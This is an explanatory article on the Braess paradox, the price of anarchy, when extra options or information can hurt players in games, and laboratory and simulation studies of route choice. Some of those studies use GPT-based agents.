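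The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the first example in 1968. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is an English translation of his paper. His network has the same layout, but every road slows down as traffic grows. With a traffic flow of 6, trips take 83 units of time without the fifth road and 92 with it. With a flow of 2, the road shortens trips from 61 to 52. With a flow of 20, nobody uses the fifth road.

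Pas and Principio (1997) showed in *Braess' paradox* that in networks of this kind the paradox occurs only in an intermediate range of demand. In the 4,000-driver network, the shortcut makes trips longer if there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. With 2,000, it cuts them from 55 minutes to 40. With 10,000, the narrow roads take 50 minutes each, so drivers prefer the wide ones and nobody uses the shortcut.

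In *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, on his website, Braess calls the result counterintuitive rather than a real paradox and attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum. That difference is necessary for the result but not sufficient. In a 1920 example by the economist Arthur Pigou, one road always takes an hour and another takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Everyone takes the second road and needs an hour, although an even split would lower the average to 45 minutes. The equilibrium is inefficient, but closing either road would not shorten anyone's trip.

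### How much harm extra roads can do

If the travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, adding roads can't make the average trip more than a third longer. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that, under this condition, the total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the lowest total that any assignment of drivers to routes could achieve. The old traffic pattern is still a possible assignment after new roads open, so that lowest total is no higher than the old total.

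Let road e take aₑx + bₑ minutes when x drivers use it, and let fₑ be the number who use it in equilibrium. The total travel time is

C(f) = Σₑ (aₑfₑ² + bₑfₑ)

One more driver on the road spends aₑfₑ + bₑ minutes there and adds aₑfₑ minutes to the other drivers' total time. The marginal cost is the sum, 2aₑfₑ + bₑ. In equilibrium, all the routes in use between two places take the same time, and no unused route is faster. In the assignment with the lowest total travel time, all the routes in use between two places have the same marginal cost, and no unused route has a lower one.

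Now halve the equilibrium traffic on every road. The marginal cost of road e becomes

2aₑ(fₑ/2) + bₑ = aₑfₑ + bₑ

which is exactly its travel time in the full equilibrium. The halved traffic therefore meets the condition for the lowest total, so it is the best way to carry half the drivers. Its cost is

C(f/2) = Σₑ (aₑfₑ²/4 + bₑfₑ/2) ≥ C(f)/4

The other half of the drivers must travel too. The time an extra driver adds to the total never falls as traffic grows, so each of these drivers adds at least what an extra driver would add at the halved traffic, which equals the time of one trip at equilibrium. Together they add at least C(f)/2. Any routing of all the drivers therefore takes at least C(f)/4 + C(f)/2 = 3C(f)/4 in total, which gives the bound.

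Roughgarden and Tardos's version of the Braess network reaches this limit. One unit of traffic crosses a network of narrow roads, which take time x when a share x of the traffic uses them, and wide roads, which always take time 1. Adding the shortcut raises every trip from 1.5 to 2, an increase of a third. By the same limit, new roads in a network where trips take 65 minutes could raise the average to at most 86 minutes and 40 seconds.

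The bound depends on travel times rising in a straight line with traffic. If the second road in Pigou's example takes xᵖ hours instead of x, everyone still uses it and needs an hour. But when p is large, moving a few drivers to the other road nearly eliminates delay on the second, so the lowest possible average time approaches zero as p grows. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, shows that the Braess paradox can also become arbitrarily severe. In some networks with n junctions, removing n/2 − 1 roads divides everyone's travel time by n/2. For the fourth-power delay formulas that transport planners often use, he gives a limit of about 2.15 on the ratio of equilibrium to optimal time.

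### How common the harm is, and how hard it is to find

In *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* (1983), Steinberg and Zangwill derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a new route to lengthen trips in a general network. From these they concluded that, under assumptions they considered reasonable, the paradox is about as likely to occur as not. Valiant and Roughgarden proved that as a random network grows, the probability approaches 1 that, for some amount of traffic, removing some set of roads would shorten trips by a constant factor.

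Neither result shows how many roads in real cities are harmful. Valiant and Roughgarden proved that some amount of traffic produces the paradox, but a given city may have more or less than that. It would also take experiments and traffic data to find out whether real drivers settle into these equilibria.

A planner who suspects one particular road can recompute the equilibrium without it. The calculation is manageable because, as Braess showed, the equilibrium solves a well-behaved minimization problem. But the harm may come from several roads together, and 20 candidate roads form more than a million possible sets. According to *Improving Selfish Routing* (2020), a set of lecture slides, finding the harmful set is NP-hard even when delays are linear. A fast method for finding it would therefore also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

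The proof uses a puzzle already known to be NP-hard. In a network of one-way streets, is there a route from s₁ to t₁ and another from s₂ to t₂ that share no junction? To turn this into a traffic problem, let the streets take no time, and add a starting point s and a destination t with these four roads:

| Road | Travel time with traffic x |
|---|---|
| s to s₁ | 1 |
| s to s₂ | x |
| t₁ to t | x |
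| t₂ to t | 1 |

If the two separate routes exist, the planner can close every other street. Half the traffic then takes each route, and every trip takes 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. If they don't exist, every trip takes 2 whichever streets the planner closes, as long as drivers can still get through. For example, two routes that cross at a junction also create a route from s₂ to t₁. All the traffic takes that route, as it took the shortcut in the Braess network, and every trip takes 1 + 1 = 2.

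A method that always came within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best result would find a network with trips shorter than 2 whenever one existed, and so would solve the puzzle. Leaving every road open already guarantees a result within a factor of 4/3 of the best. So unless P = NP, no fast method can give a better guarantee than leaving every road open. This limit applies to the worst case, and a method without such a guarantee may still work well on many real networks.

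### Why nobody gives up the option alone

Suppose two players can only cooperate, and each gets 3. If both then gain the option to defect, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

If only Row gains the option to defect, her payoff rises from 3 to 4 and Column's falls from 3 to 0. If Column then gains it too, his payoff rises from 0 to 1 and hers falls from 4 to 1. Each new option raises its holder's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3, so both players end up 2 worse off than if neither could defect.

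Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are the same as in the T and B game, but Column's are different. In the T and B game, Row gains by giving up B because Column then goes back to L. In the prisoner's dilemma, Column defects whether or not Row can, so if only Row gave up defecting, her payoff would fall from 1 to 0. She would gain only from an agreement that also bound Column.

The drivers have the same problem. All 4,000 would be better off if the city closed the shortcut, but a driver who committed to avoiding it while the others kept using it would take 85 minutes instead of 80.

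### Roads that only some drivers know about

Telling drivers about an existing road can have the same effect as building one. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study this in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, with navigation apps in mind. In their model, each group of drivers knows only some of the roads and takes the fastest route it knows. The informational Braess paradox occurs when only one group learns about more roads and its trips then take longer.

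In one of their examples, two roads lead from the origin to a midpoint, two more lead from the midpoint to the destination, and a bypass runs directly from the origin to the destination. The table converts their numbers to minutes, with x in thousands of cars.

| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| P, origin to midpoint | 5x |
| Q, origin to midpoint | 10x + 7.5 |
| R, midpoint to destination | 13⅓x |
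| S, midpoint to destination | 20 |
| Bypass | 10x |

There are 3,250 commuters, who know Q, R and the bypass, and 1,000 locals, who know P, S and the bypass. In equilibrium, 750 commuters take Q and R, the other 2,500 take the bypass, and the locals take P and S. Every trip takes 25 minutes.

Now an app tells the commuters about P. If the locals kept to their route, the commuters' trips would fall to 22.5 minutes. But the extra cars on P would raise the locals' trip to about 29 minutes, so they move to the bypass. In the new equilibrium, 1,500 commuters take P and R, and the other 1,750 share the bypass with the locals. Every trip takes 27.5 minutes. The direct effect saves the commuters 2.5 minutes, and the reaction effect adds 5 minutes to their trips.

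The ordinary Braess paradox can't occur in this network because it is series-parallel, meaning it can be built up by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Acemoglu and colleagues recount that Igal Milchtaich proved in 2006 that no choice of delays produces the paradox in such a network. The informational paradox is harder to rule out. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a network is immune, whatever the delays and whatever each driver knows, only if it is a chain of blocks in which each route through a block has a road that no other route through that block uses. The example doesn't meet this condition because the route along P and R shares P with one route and R with another. Acemoglu and colleagues expect few real road networks to meet it.

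Their result shows that every other network has some set of delays that produces the paradox, but not that typical delays produce it. Whether a network is immune also depends on how harm is defined. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) identifies ring-shaped networks as immune, and shows that every network is immune under an alternative definition of performance, closer to the one in the original paradox.

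### News that destroys insurance

Public information can hurt everyone even without congestion. Suppose that one of two farmers will harvest 100 and the other nothing, with equal chances. Each gets utility √c from consuming c, so both dislike risk. If they agree in advance to share the harvest, each gets 50 for certain, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

Before they can sign the agreement, a forecaster announces which farm will have the harvest. The farmer who will have it now has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore has an even chance of ending up with 100 or nothing, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A certain 25 would give the same utility, so each would have given up to half of their 50 to prevent the announcement.

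A farmer who learned the forecast in secret would gain from it, so the direct effect of the information is positive. She would sign when her harvest was going to fail and make an excuse when it wasn't, which would give her an expected utility of (10 + 7.07)/2, or about 8.54. The loss comes from the other farmer also knowing the forecast, because he then refuses to share when she needs him to.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this contrast between private and public benefits famous in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He considers an economy with perfect markets in which people are uncertain only about which state of the world will occur, and concludes that the community as a whole should pay nothing for an outsider to tell everyone the state in advance.

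The announcement does no harm if the farmers have already signed a binding agreement. It could also help them if they could use the news to produce more. For example, if a farmer who learned of a coming failure could plant another crop worth 20, the announcement would give each farmer an expected utility of (10 + √20)/2, or about 7.24, which is slightly better than sharing without it. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects in an economy without insurance contracts. Public information helps people prepare for shocks, but it also makes it harder for them to trade risks with one another. Under some conditions the second effect is larger, and free, accurate information makes society worse off.

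Opening a new market can also hurt everyone. The economist Oliver Hart gave an example in 1975, for an economy in which people can't insure against every risk. Prices provide some protection, as when a poor harvest drives up the price of grain and so protects farmers' incomes. A new market can change those prices, and each trader takes prices as given, ignoring how their own trades affect other people's protection. Everyone can lose only if some risks remain uninsurable after the market opens. If the new market made every remaining risk insurable, the resulting equilibrium would be efficient, so the old outcome could not have been better for everyone.

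### Springs, power grids and random walks

Physical systems can behave like the Braess network even though they involve no choices. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device built by Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz. A spring hangs from a support, a short string connects it to a second spring, and the second spring carries a weight. Two longer strings hang slack, one from the support to the top of the second spring and the other from the bottom of the first spring to the weight.

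Suppose each spring stretches by 1 meter under the full weight, the slack strings are 1.1 meters long, and the other lengths are negligible. The weight then hangs 2 meters below the support. When someone cuts the short string, the slack strings tighten and the springs share the load, so each spring stretches by only half a meter. The weight rises to 1.6 meters below the support.

In this device, force corresponds to traffic and length corresponds to travel time. The springs settle where their potential energy is lowest, and the drivers' equilibrium minimizes a similar sum, although no driver is trying to minimize it. The 4/3 bound therefore also applies to the springs. Roughgarden and Tardos show that cutting any number of strings and springs can't reduce the distance to less than 3/4 of what it was.

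The same kind of effect occurs in models of supply networks such as power grids. *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013) finds in simulations that harmful links are common whatever the layout and become more common as networks grow, though large effects become very rare. Power lines don't have beliefs about each other or make agreements, so these results show how widely the mathematics applies but are not evidence about how people or other agents respond to each other's options.

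*The Kemeny-Braess Paradox in Random Graphs* (2026) removes congestion as well. It studies Kemeny's constant, the average time a walker moving at random through a network takes to reach a random destination. In a large random network with n nodes, if nodes have fewer than about 6.5 × ln n links on average, there is very probably a missing link whose addition would increase this time. Above that threshold, there is very probably no such link.

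## Theorems on when extra options and information stay safe in games

In the T and B game, Row's payoff fell from 3 to 1 when she gained B, because Column knew about it and switched from L to R. Suppose instead that Column isn't sure whether Row has B, and let p now be the probability he gives to her having it. She will play B if she has it and T if she doesn't, so L gives him an expected payoff of 2(1 − p), while R gives him 1. He plays L if p is below one half and R if p is above it. Row's payoff therefore depends on p as well as on whether she has B.

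| | Row has only T | Row also has B |
|---|---|---|
| **p below 1/2: Column plays L** | 3 | 4 |
| **p above 1/2: Column plays R** | 0 | 1 |

At any given p, Row gets 1 more with B than without it. Her payoff falls by 3 when p rises past one half, whether or not she has B. She does worst when she lacks B but Column believes she has it. The original example compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, so it changed her options and his beliefs at the same time.

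### Neyman's theorem

The classical examples of harmful information compare the equilibria of two games that are supposed to differ only in how much one player knows. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that this comparison is untenable because the other players in the second game know that the player is better informed, so their information has changed too. He instead places both situations inside one compounded game with incomplete information, and proves that a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information becomes finer.

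In the earlier game, Row decides whether to deal with Column, who may know the state. She gives probability p to his knowing it. Column picks the special act that suits the state if he knows it and the general act if he doesn't, so Row expects 2(1 − p) from dealing and 1 from staying out. She deals if p is below one half and stays out if it is above. In both cases Column does better if he knows the state, getting 3 instead of 2 when she deals and 1.2 instead of 0.8 when she stays out.

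This works in general because the other players can't tell which version of the player they face, so they behave the same way toward both. Only the direct effect remains, and by the menu result it can't be negative.

Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* solves three versions of a game of this kind. A player who doesn't know the state gets 2. If the player knows the state and this is common knowledge, the payoff falls to 1. If the player knows the state but the opponent wrongly believes the player doesn't, the payoff rises to 3. Liu argues that relaxing common knowledge removes the act-state dependence, because choosing to become informed no longer changes the probabilities of the opponent's acts.

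Secrecy does not help every kind of player, though. Liu also studies players who have a set of probabilities and follow the worst-case rule. One of them prefers less information even when the opponent would never find out about the extra information. The cause is the same dilation that made the agent refuse to learn whether two coins matched.

### What the theorem leaves in place

Neyman's theorem shows that having information does not itself harm an expected-utility maximizer, but the classical comparison is not always a mistake. Liu's player first chooses which of two games to enter, and the opponent knows which one they are playing. A firm that decides publicly whether to install equipment for watching a rival's output faces the same kind of choice. The two games are then parts of one larger game, and the player should choose between them by comparing their equilibria.

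Acquiring an option in secret may not protect the player either. Suppose Column can't see whether Row buys B, but knows that she can. B is worth 1 to her at any p, so she will buy it if it costs less than 1. Column can work this out, so he plays R, and she ends up with 1 minus the price. If B costs more than 1, she won't buy it, he plays L, and she gets 3. Row therefore does better when the price is above 1.

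To gain from B, Row needs Column to be unaware of the opportunity or to think it unlikely that she has B. The payoff of 3 in Liu's last version also depends on a false belief, which may not survive repeated play if opponents learn from experience how often they face informed players. The paradox therefore persists in another form, because a player can be hurt by other people's beliefs about her extra knowledge or options, though not by the knowledge or options themselves. She often can't acquire them without changing those beliefs.

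### Two players with opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses, more options or private information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff, even if the opponent knows the player has them.

The proof uses the amount a player can guarantee. For each of her strategies, Row can ask how little it would give her against the most damaging reply, and then choose the strategy for which this minimum is highest. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a finite zero-sum game this guarantee, allowing for randomized strategies, equals her equilibrium payoff. With u(a, b) as her payoff,

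value = maxₐ min_b u(a, b)

A new option or a private signal gives a player more strategies to choose from. Each old strategy still guarantees the same payoff, so the highest payoff she can guarantee can't fall.

*On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games* (Dreef and Borm, 2003) gives an example with two equally likely states. The table shows what Column pays Row.

| | State 1: left | State 1: right | State 2: left | State 2: right |
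|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If neither player knows the state, Row plays top, Column plays right, and Row gets an average of 2.5. If she learns the state and Column keeps playing right, she plays bottom in state 1 and top in state 2 and averages 3.5, so the direct effect is +1. If Column knows that she is informed, he plays left 2/7 of the time, which holds her to about 2.79, so the reaction effect is about −0.71. The reaction effect can't outweigh the direct gain, because Row can always ignore the state and play top, which gives her at least 2.5 on average whatever Column does.

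If Column already knows the state, learning it raises Row's payoff by the same 2/7, from about 1.86 to about 2.14. But if neither player knows the state, a public announcement lowers Row's payoff from 2.5 to about 2.14 because it also informs Column, so the guarantee doesn't cover information given to both players. In *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (2003), Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that when both players of a zero-sum game receive the same information, its effect can alternate between gains and losses in almost any pattern as the information becomes more detailed. When only one player receives the information, more detail never hurts that player.

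*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) extends the guarantee to games with continuous signals and acts, under some technical conditions. Its proof takes the two changes in the opposite order. It starts from the equilibrium in which the player has the worse signal and switches the opponent to the strategy she would use against a better-informed player. This can't hurt the player, since the opponent's original strategy was her most damaging one. With the opponent's strategy fixed, the player faces a one-person decision, so by Blackwell's theorem the better signal can't hurt the player either.

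The restriction to two players matters. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Adding a bystander to the T and B game would leave Row's loss unchanged.

### Ranking information in zero-sum games

Blackwell's order compares signals for one person. In a game, each player has a signal and the two may be correlated, so we have to compare whole information structures, meaning the joint probabilities of the state and both signals. The economist Marcin Pęski found the right order for zero-sum games in 2008, and *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) extended it to countably many signals. Structure μ is at least as good for Row as structure ν in every zero-sum game if and only if some garbling of Row's signal in μ gives the same structure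 as some garbling of Column's signal in ν. If Column has only one possible signal in both structures, this reduces to Blackwell's condition.

A player's winnings can depend on how her signal correlates with her opponent's, as well as on its accuracy. In an example from Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, two players each guess which of four equally likely numbers is correct. The first player wins 12 from the second if only she is right, 5 if both are right, and nothing otherwise. If both see the same signal, which is right 90% of the time, they name the same number and she wins an average of 4.5. If their signals are independent, with hers right 85% of the time and his 90%, she wins an average of about 4.85. She gains even though her signal is less accurate, because he is no longer always right when she is.

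This doesn't contradict Pęski's theorem, because a garbling adds noise only to her signal and so can't turn two identical signals into independent ones. When Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel garble her copy of the shared signal until it is right 85% of the time, her winnings fall to about 4.26.

Lehrer and Rosenberg show that the guarantee also holds in long repeated zero-sum games in which only one player receives a signal about the state, even though a player who acts on private information gradually reveals it. One signal is at least as good as another for the informed player in every such game exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. The informed player can always choose to use less of the information, and so reveal less.

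### Shared interests and a single best outcome

Players who always receive the same payoff can act like a single agent. The joint plan with the highest expected payoff is an equilibrium, since no player can raise the shared payoff by deviating. If a player gains an option or a signal, the old plan is still available, so the best equilibrium can't get worse.

The guarantee for shared interests covers only the best equilibrium, and the players might still settle on a worse one. In the version of the driving game where keeping right gives both drivers 2 and keeping left gives both 1, if the drivers can at first only keep right, letting them also keep left adds an equilibrium in which each gets 1. They then need some way to coordinate on keeping right.

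Their payoffs don't have to be identical. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2001), in *Positive value of information in games*, consider games in which, given the players' information, there is a single Pareto-efficient payoff profile. A profile lists one payoff for each player, and it is Pareto-efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. That single profile gives every player their highest feasible payoff. Nobody can gain by deviating from it, so it is an equilibrium. With coarser information, the players can achieve only outcomes that they could also achieve with the finer information, so no equilibrium under the coarser information can give anyone more. The same reasoning covers a lone decision-maker, whose highest feasible payoff is the single efficient profile.

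Bassan and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary in a particular sense. For any convex polyhedron of feasible payoff profiles with more than one efficient point, some game with those feasible payoffs has an equilibrium under coarser information that one player strictly prefers to every equilibrium under finer information. So the set of feasible payoffs alone guarantees that information is safe only if one profile is best for everyone. But a particular game that fails the condition may still be safe. All but trivial zero-sum games fail it, yet a player who learns something privately in a zero-sum game is not made worse off.

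In their card game, which Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell, no single profile is best for both players. The first player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, then the second player guesses. If they guess the same color, each gets $2. Otherwise the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the other color, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true color and get $2. The table also includes the cases in which only one player has seen the card. In every case, both players know who has seen it.

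| Who has seen the card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 3 | 3 |
| **Only the first** | 2 | 2 |
| **Only the second** | 1 | 4 |
| **Both** | 2 | 2 |

If only the first player has seen the card, her guess reveals its color and the second player copies her. She can't prevent this by promising to guess at random, because if he ever responded with the other color, she would want to guess the true one. Seeing the card therefore costs her $1 if he hasn't seen it and gains her $1 if he has.

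### Comparisons that cover every game

*Comparison of information structures* (Gossner, 1997) ranks information structures across all games by the outcomes they make possible. It uses correlated equilibria, in which players may base their acts on related signals, as drivers do at a traffic light. Gossner calls one structure richer than another if, in every game, it allows every correlated equilibrium outcome that the other allows, so a richer structure can always make all the players at least as well off. He proves that one structure is richer exactly when the players can use their signals from it to faithfully reproduce the signals they would have received from the other.

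This condition is harder to meet than Blackwell's, because being able to ignore a signal is no longer enough. Once both players have seen the card, they can't get back to the outcome that gave them $3 each, since whoever was about to name the wrong color would rather name the right one. So seeing the card is not richer than not seeing it.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, start from the set of outcomes that could arise if the players had at least the information in a given structure. Giving the players more information shrinks this set, because a player who knows more has more ways to notice that a proposed act is a mistake. For example, seeing the card removes the $3 outcome. Bergemann and Morris's ordering of information structures and Gossner's both describe which outcomes can be equilibria, but they do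 not establish that a particular player will prefer the ones that remain.

Fewer pairs of information sources can be ranked when everyone must benefit than under Blackwell's order. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) studies people who decide one after another and learn from earlier choices. It defines one source as more socially valuable than another if every person does at least as well with it in every decision problem and every equilibrium. A more socially valuable source is always better in Blackwell's sense, but the converse fails, so giving everyone a better signal can leave someone later in the sequence worse off. That person's own signal has improved, so the loss must come from learning less from earlier choices.

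### Changes that are not garblings

Bertschinger and colleagues' claim that almost any game allows harmful information is compatible with the guarantee for zero-sum games because of which changes to a game they allow. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes a game by adjustable numbers, such as a signal's error rate in each state, and measures information with a single score. Some small change to these numbers raises the score and lowers a player's payoff, unless the same direction of change raises both the score and the payoff fastest.

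Their example with a lone agent shows why this is so common. Two states are equally likely. Acting yields 1 in the second state and −2 in the first, while not acting yields 0. With a signal that errs 10% of the time in both states, an ideal agent who follows it gets 0.35 on average. If the error rate rises to 12% in the first state and falls to 7% in the second, mutual information rises from 0.53 to 0.55 bits, but the agent's average payoff falls to 0.345. This is because wrongly acting in the first state, which is now more common, loses 2, while wrongly not acting in the second forgoes only 1. The new signal isn't better in Blackwell's sense, so his theorem doesn't rule out a lower payoff.

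The conditions for harming every player at once are stricter. First, some small change must lower all their payoffs, which is impossible in a constant-sum game. Second, the direction in which the score rises fastest must not be a combination, with nonnegative weights, of the directions in which the players' payoffs rise fastest. Bertschinger and colleagues expect the second condition to hold in most games with more adjustable parameters than players. They also find harm to both players in a game where one sees the other's move through a noisy signal. When the players sometimes make mistakes, this game has an equilibrium in which both would gain from more noise.

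In the following table, the guarantee holds if more options or better information, in Blackwell's sense, can't lower the player's equilibrium payoff. Players maximize expected utility except where noted.

| Setting | Guarantee | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Lone agent** | Holds | The agent can ignore the addition, and nobody reacts. |
| **Game in which the others' beliefs stay fixed** | Holds | Only the direct effect remains. |
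| **The same, but the player follows the worst-case rule** | Fails for information | Dilation can make the direct effect negative. |
| **General game in which the others know of the addition** | Fails | The reaction effect can outweigh the direct gain. |
| **Two-player zero-sum game, one player gains** | Holds | The player's old strategies still guarantee the old payoff. |
| **Two-player zero-sum game, both learn the same fact** | Fails | The opponent's gain from learning can be larger. |
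| **Identical payoffs** | Holds for the best equilibrium | The old joint plan is still available. |
| **One payoff profile that is best for everyone** | Holds for the best equilibrium, when information improves | Coarser information offers no outcome that anyone prefers. |

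## Added and closed roads in laboratory experiments and real traffic

The Braess paradox is a prediction about where traffic settles after drivers have adjusted to a new road. In laboratory networks designed to produce the paradox, volunteers who choose routes for money settle close to the predicted equilibrium and earn less than they did without the extra road. The evidence from real cities is weaker, because the best-known cases lack a comparison of travel times for the same trips before and after a road was added or closed.

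### Eighteen drivers and a free link

Rapoport, Kugler, Dugar and Gisches published the standard experiment in 2009. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes its design. Groups of 18 American students chose routes through a network shaped like the one with 4,000 drivers. A narrow road cost each driver on it 10 points for every driver using it, and a wide road always cost each driver 210. An even split between the two routes cost everyone 300 points. A free link between the narrow roads should draw in all 18 drivers and raise each driver's cost to 360. Players received 420 points a round minus their travel cost, so the link should cut their earnings from 120 to 60.

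Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and three played in the opposite order. The order made no difference. Without the link, the groups split almost exactly in half. With it, an average of 14.82 of the 18 players took the new route, according to figures in Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. By the last round, everyone in all six groups was taking the new route.

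If one driver had used the link while the others kept to their old routes, that driver's cost would have fallen from 300 to 190 points, a direct saving of 110. The reaction effect added 170 points to the cost. Players could lose without reaching the equilibrium exactly. In a round with 15 players on the new route, two on one old route and one on the other, they would earn about 82 points on average, still well below 120.

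The players took many rounds to converge, although the new route was always the best choice for each of them, as it was for the 4,000 drivers. Their earnings halved, but this overstates the drop in performance. Travel costs rose by only 20%, and the experimenters subtracted them from a fixed sum to calculate earnings.

Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight groups of 18 Japanese students, who each received 400 points a round and were paid an average of 4,302 yen for about two hours. In equilibrium, players would earn 100 points without the link and 40 with it. Across the four versions of the experiment, they averaged 93 to 96 points without the link and 47 to 59 with it. All 144 players earned more without it.

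The players were also asked which network they preferred. Of the 144 players, 83 wanted the link before trying it, but only 10 did after 40 rounds with it. They then learned that their preferences would decide which network they used next. A majority in every group chose to go back to the network without the link, and average earnings returned to about 96. No group had managed to leave the link unused during the 40 rounds when it was available.

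### Larger networks and different information

The simple network is an easy test of the theory because one route is best whatever the other players do. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) used a harder test, a network with four routes and two free links that created two more. In equilibrium, 6 players take one new route and 12 take the other, but neither route is best whatever the others do. The links raise everyone's equilibrium travel cost from 190 to 240.

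Ten groups of 18 students played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without them. Players earned an average of $15.57 each, plus $5 for showing up. Half the groups saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round. Players in the other groups learned only their own payoff and how many others had taken the same roads. The table gives averages per round, with earnings in points.

| | On new routes, all 60 rounds | On new routes, last 10 rounds | Earnings with links | Earnings without links |
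|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Saw everyone's choices** | 14.0 of 18 | 15.8 of 18 | 56.6 | 91.0 |
| **Saw only their own route** | 13.1 of 18 | 14.9 of 18 | 62.9 | 93.5 |
| **Equilibrium** | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 50 | 100 |

In every group, at least 14 players on average used the new routes in the last 10 rounds. Most of the players still on the old routes belonged to a minority who chose them repeatedly. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that these players may have been trying to signal others to follow them, which would have raised everyone's earnings. Players could not talk to each other, so the experiment did not test whether a group could have solved the problem by discussing it.

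Players who saw more information earned less, both with and without the added links. With the links, this was partly because they reached the bad equilibrium sooner, and by the last 10 rounds the groups with more and less information earned almost the same. Reaching equilibrium sooner can't explain the smaller gap without the links, because equilibrium there gives the highest possible average earnings.

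*Network Architecture and Traffic Flows* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2007; journal version 2009) also found that adding a link lowered payoffs as predicted. Total traffic on each route was near equilibrium, with some systematic deviations. A simple learning model, in which players repeat choices that have paid well, reproduced the main features of those deviations. Gisches and Rapoport found that a similar model fitted their results. Players can therefore reach the worse equilibrium through trial and error, without working out what everyone else will do.

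Aoki and colleagues summarize a Hong Kong experiment by Rapoport, Mak and Zwick (2006) that was larger than the 2009 experiment, which had six groups. Twelve groups of 20 students played only the network with the link. Each player could have earned 180 points if the group had split evenly between the old routes, but all the groups converged on the new route, where each player earned 90.

Goodyear and colleagues repeated the 2009 experiment with groups of 18 agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The results depended heavily on how the researchers described past rounds to the agents. When agents saw a full transcript with everyone's choices and their own payoffs, an average of 4.7 took the new route. When they saw a summary of their own choices and how much more they could have earned each time, an average of 17.7 did. The agents given summaries generally earned less in the network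 with the link, because they were better at finding the route that was best for them individually.

### Navigation apps and shared traffic reports

A navigation app that finds each user the fastest route helps traffic reach equilibrium, and in a Braess network the added road makes trips slower at equilibrium. Apps could help drivers avoid the paradox if they instead steered some of them away from the crowded route.

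In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated drivers who chose routes using either their own past travel times or predictions like those in an app. Each road was a row of cells, and a car could move forward only when the next cell was empty, so jams formed and spread from one road to another. With either kind of information, traffic settled into the equilibria that the researchers had previously found by assigning cars to routes, including equilibria in which the new road made every trip longer. These results are strong evidence that better information alone need not remove the paradox, but the quality of the simulation depends on how closely its route-choice rules match real drivers' choices.

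Experiments on information during a trip give mixed results. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tested a network in which, according to equilibrium models, giving drivers live information makes travel worse for everyone. Twelve groups of 12 people played for money, and the paradox appeared in 11 of the groups. *Route vs. Segment* (Mak, Gisches and Rapoport, 2014) tested a different network, with eight routes, where the predicted equilibrium was the same with or without live information. Five groups of 18 committed to a whole route at the start, and five others saw where everyone was at each junction before choosing the next road. The information had no significant effect on route choice, and over 50 rounds both sets of groups came close to the predicted equilibrium.

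Shared information can also cause congestion even when traffic is not in equilibrium. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied two identical roads on which the average trip takes 60 minutes if traffic splits evenly. Groups of 50 GPT agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, and their trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers might follow the tip and crowd that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes.

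Any agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone, and no road had been added, so this isn't the Braess paradox. The agents all expected a reaction that didn't happen. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed near an even split, with trips averaging about 62 minutes, whether they received the tip and warning or the previous day's travel times. People varied in how they responded, unlike the agents, nearly all of which responded the same way. Agents using two other companies' models also moved toward avoiding the recommended road, but they didn't get stuck on one road. A newer GPT model at its default setting got stuck even without the warning.

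When people shared the roads with these agents, the people learned to take the empty road. In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80, a difference that an average for the whole group would hide. None of these studies measured what happened on real streets when drivers began using an app, so they identify ways that apps could do harm but not how often this happens.

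### Stuttgart, New York and Seoul

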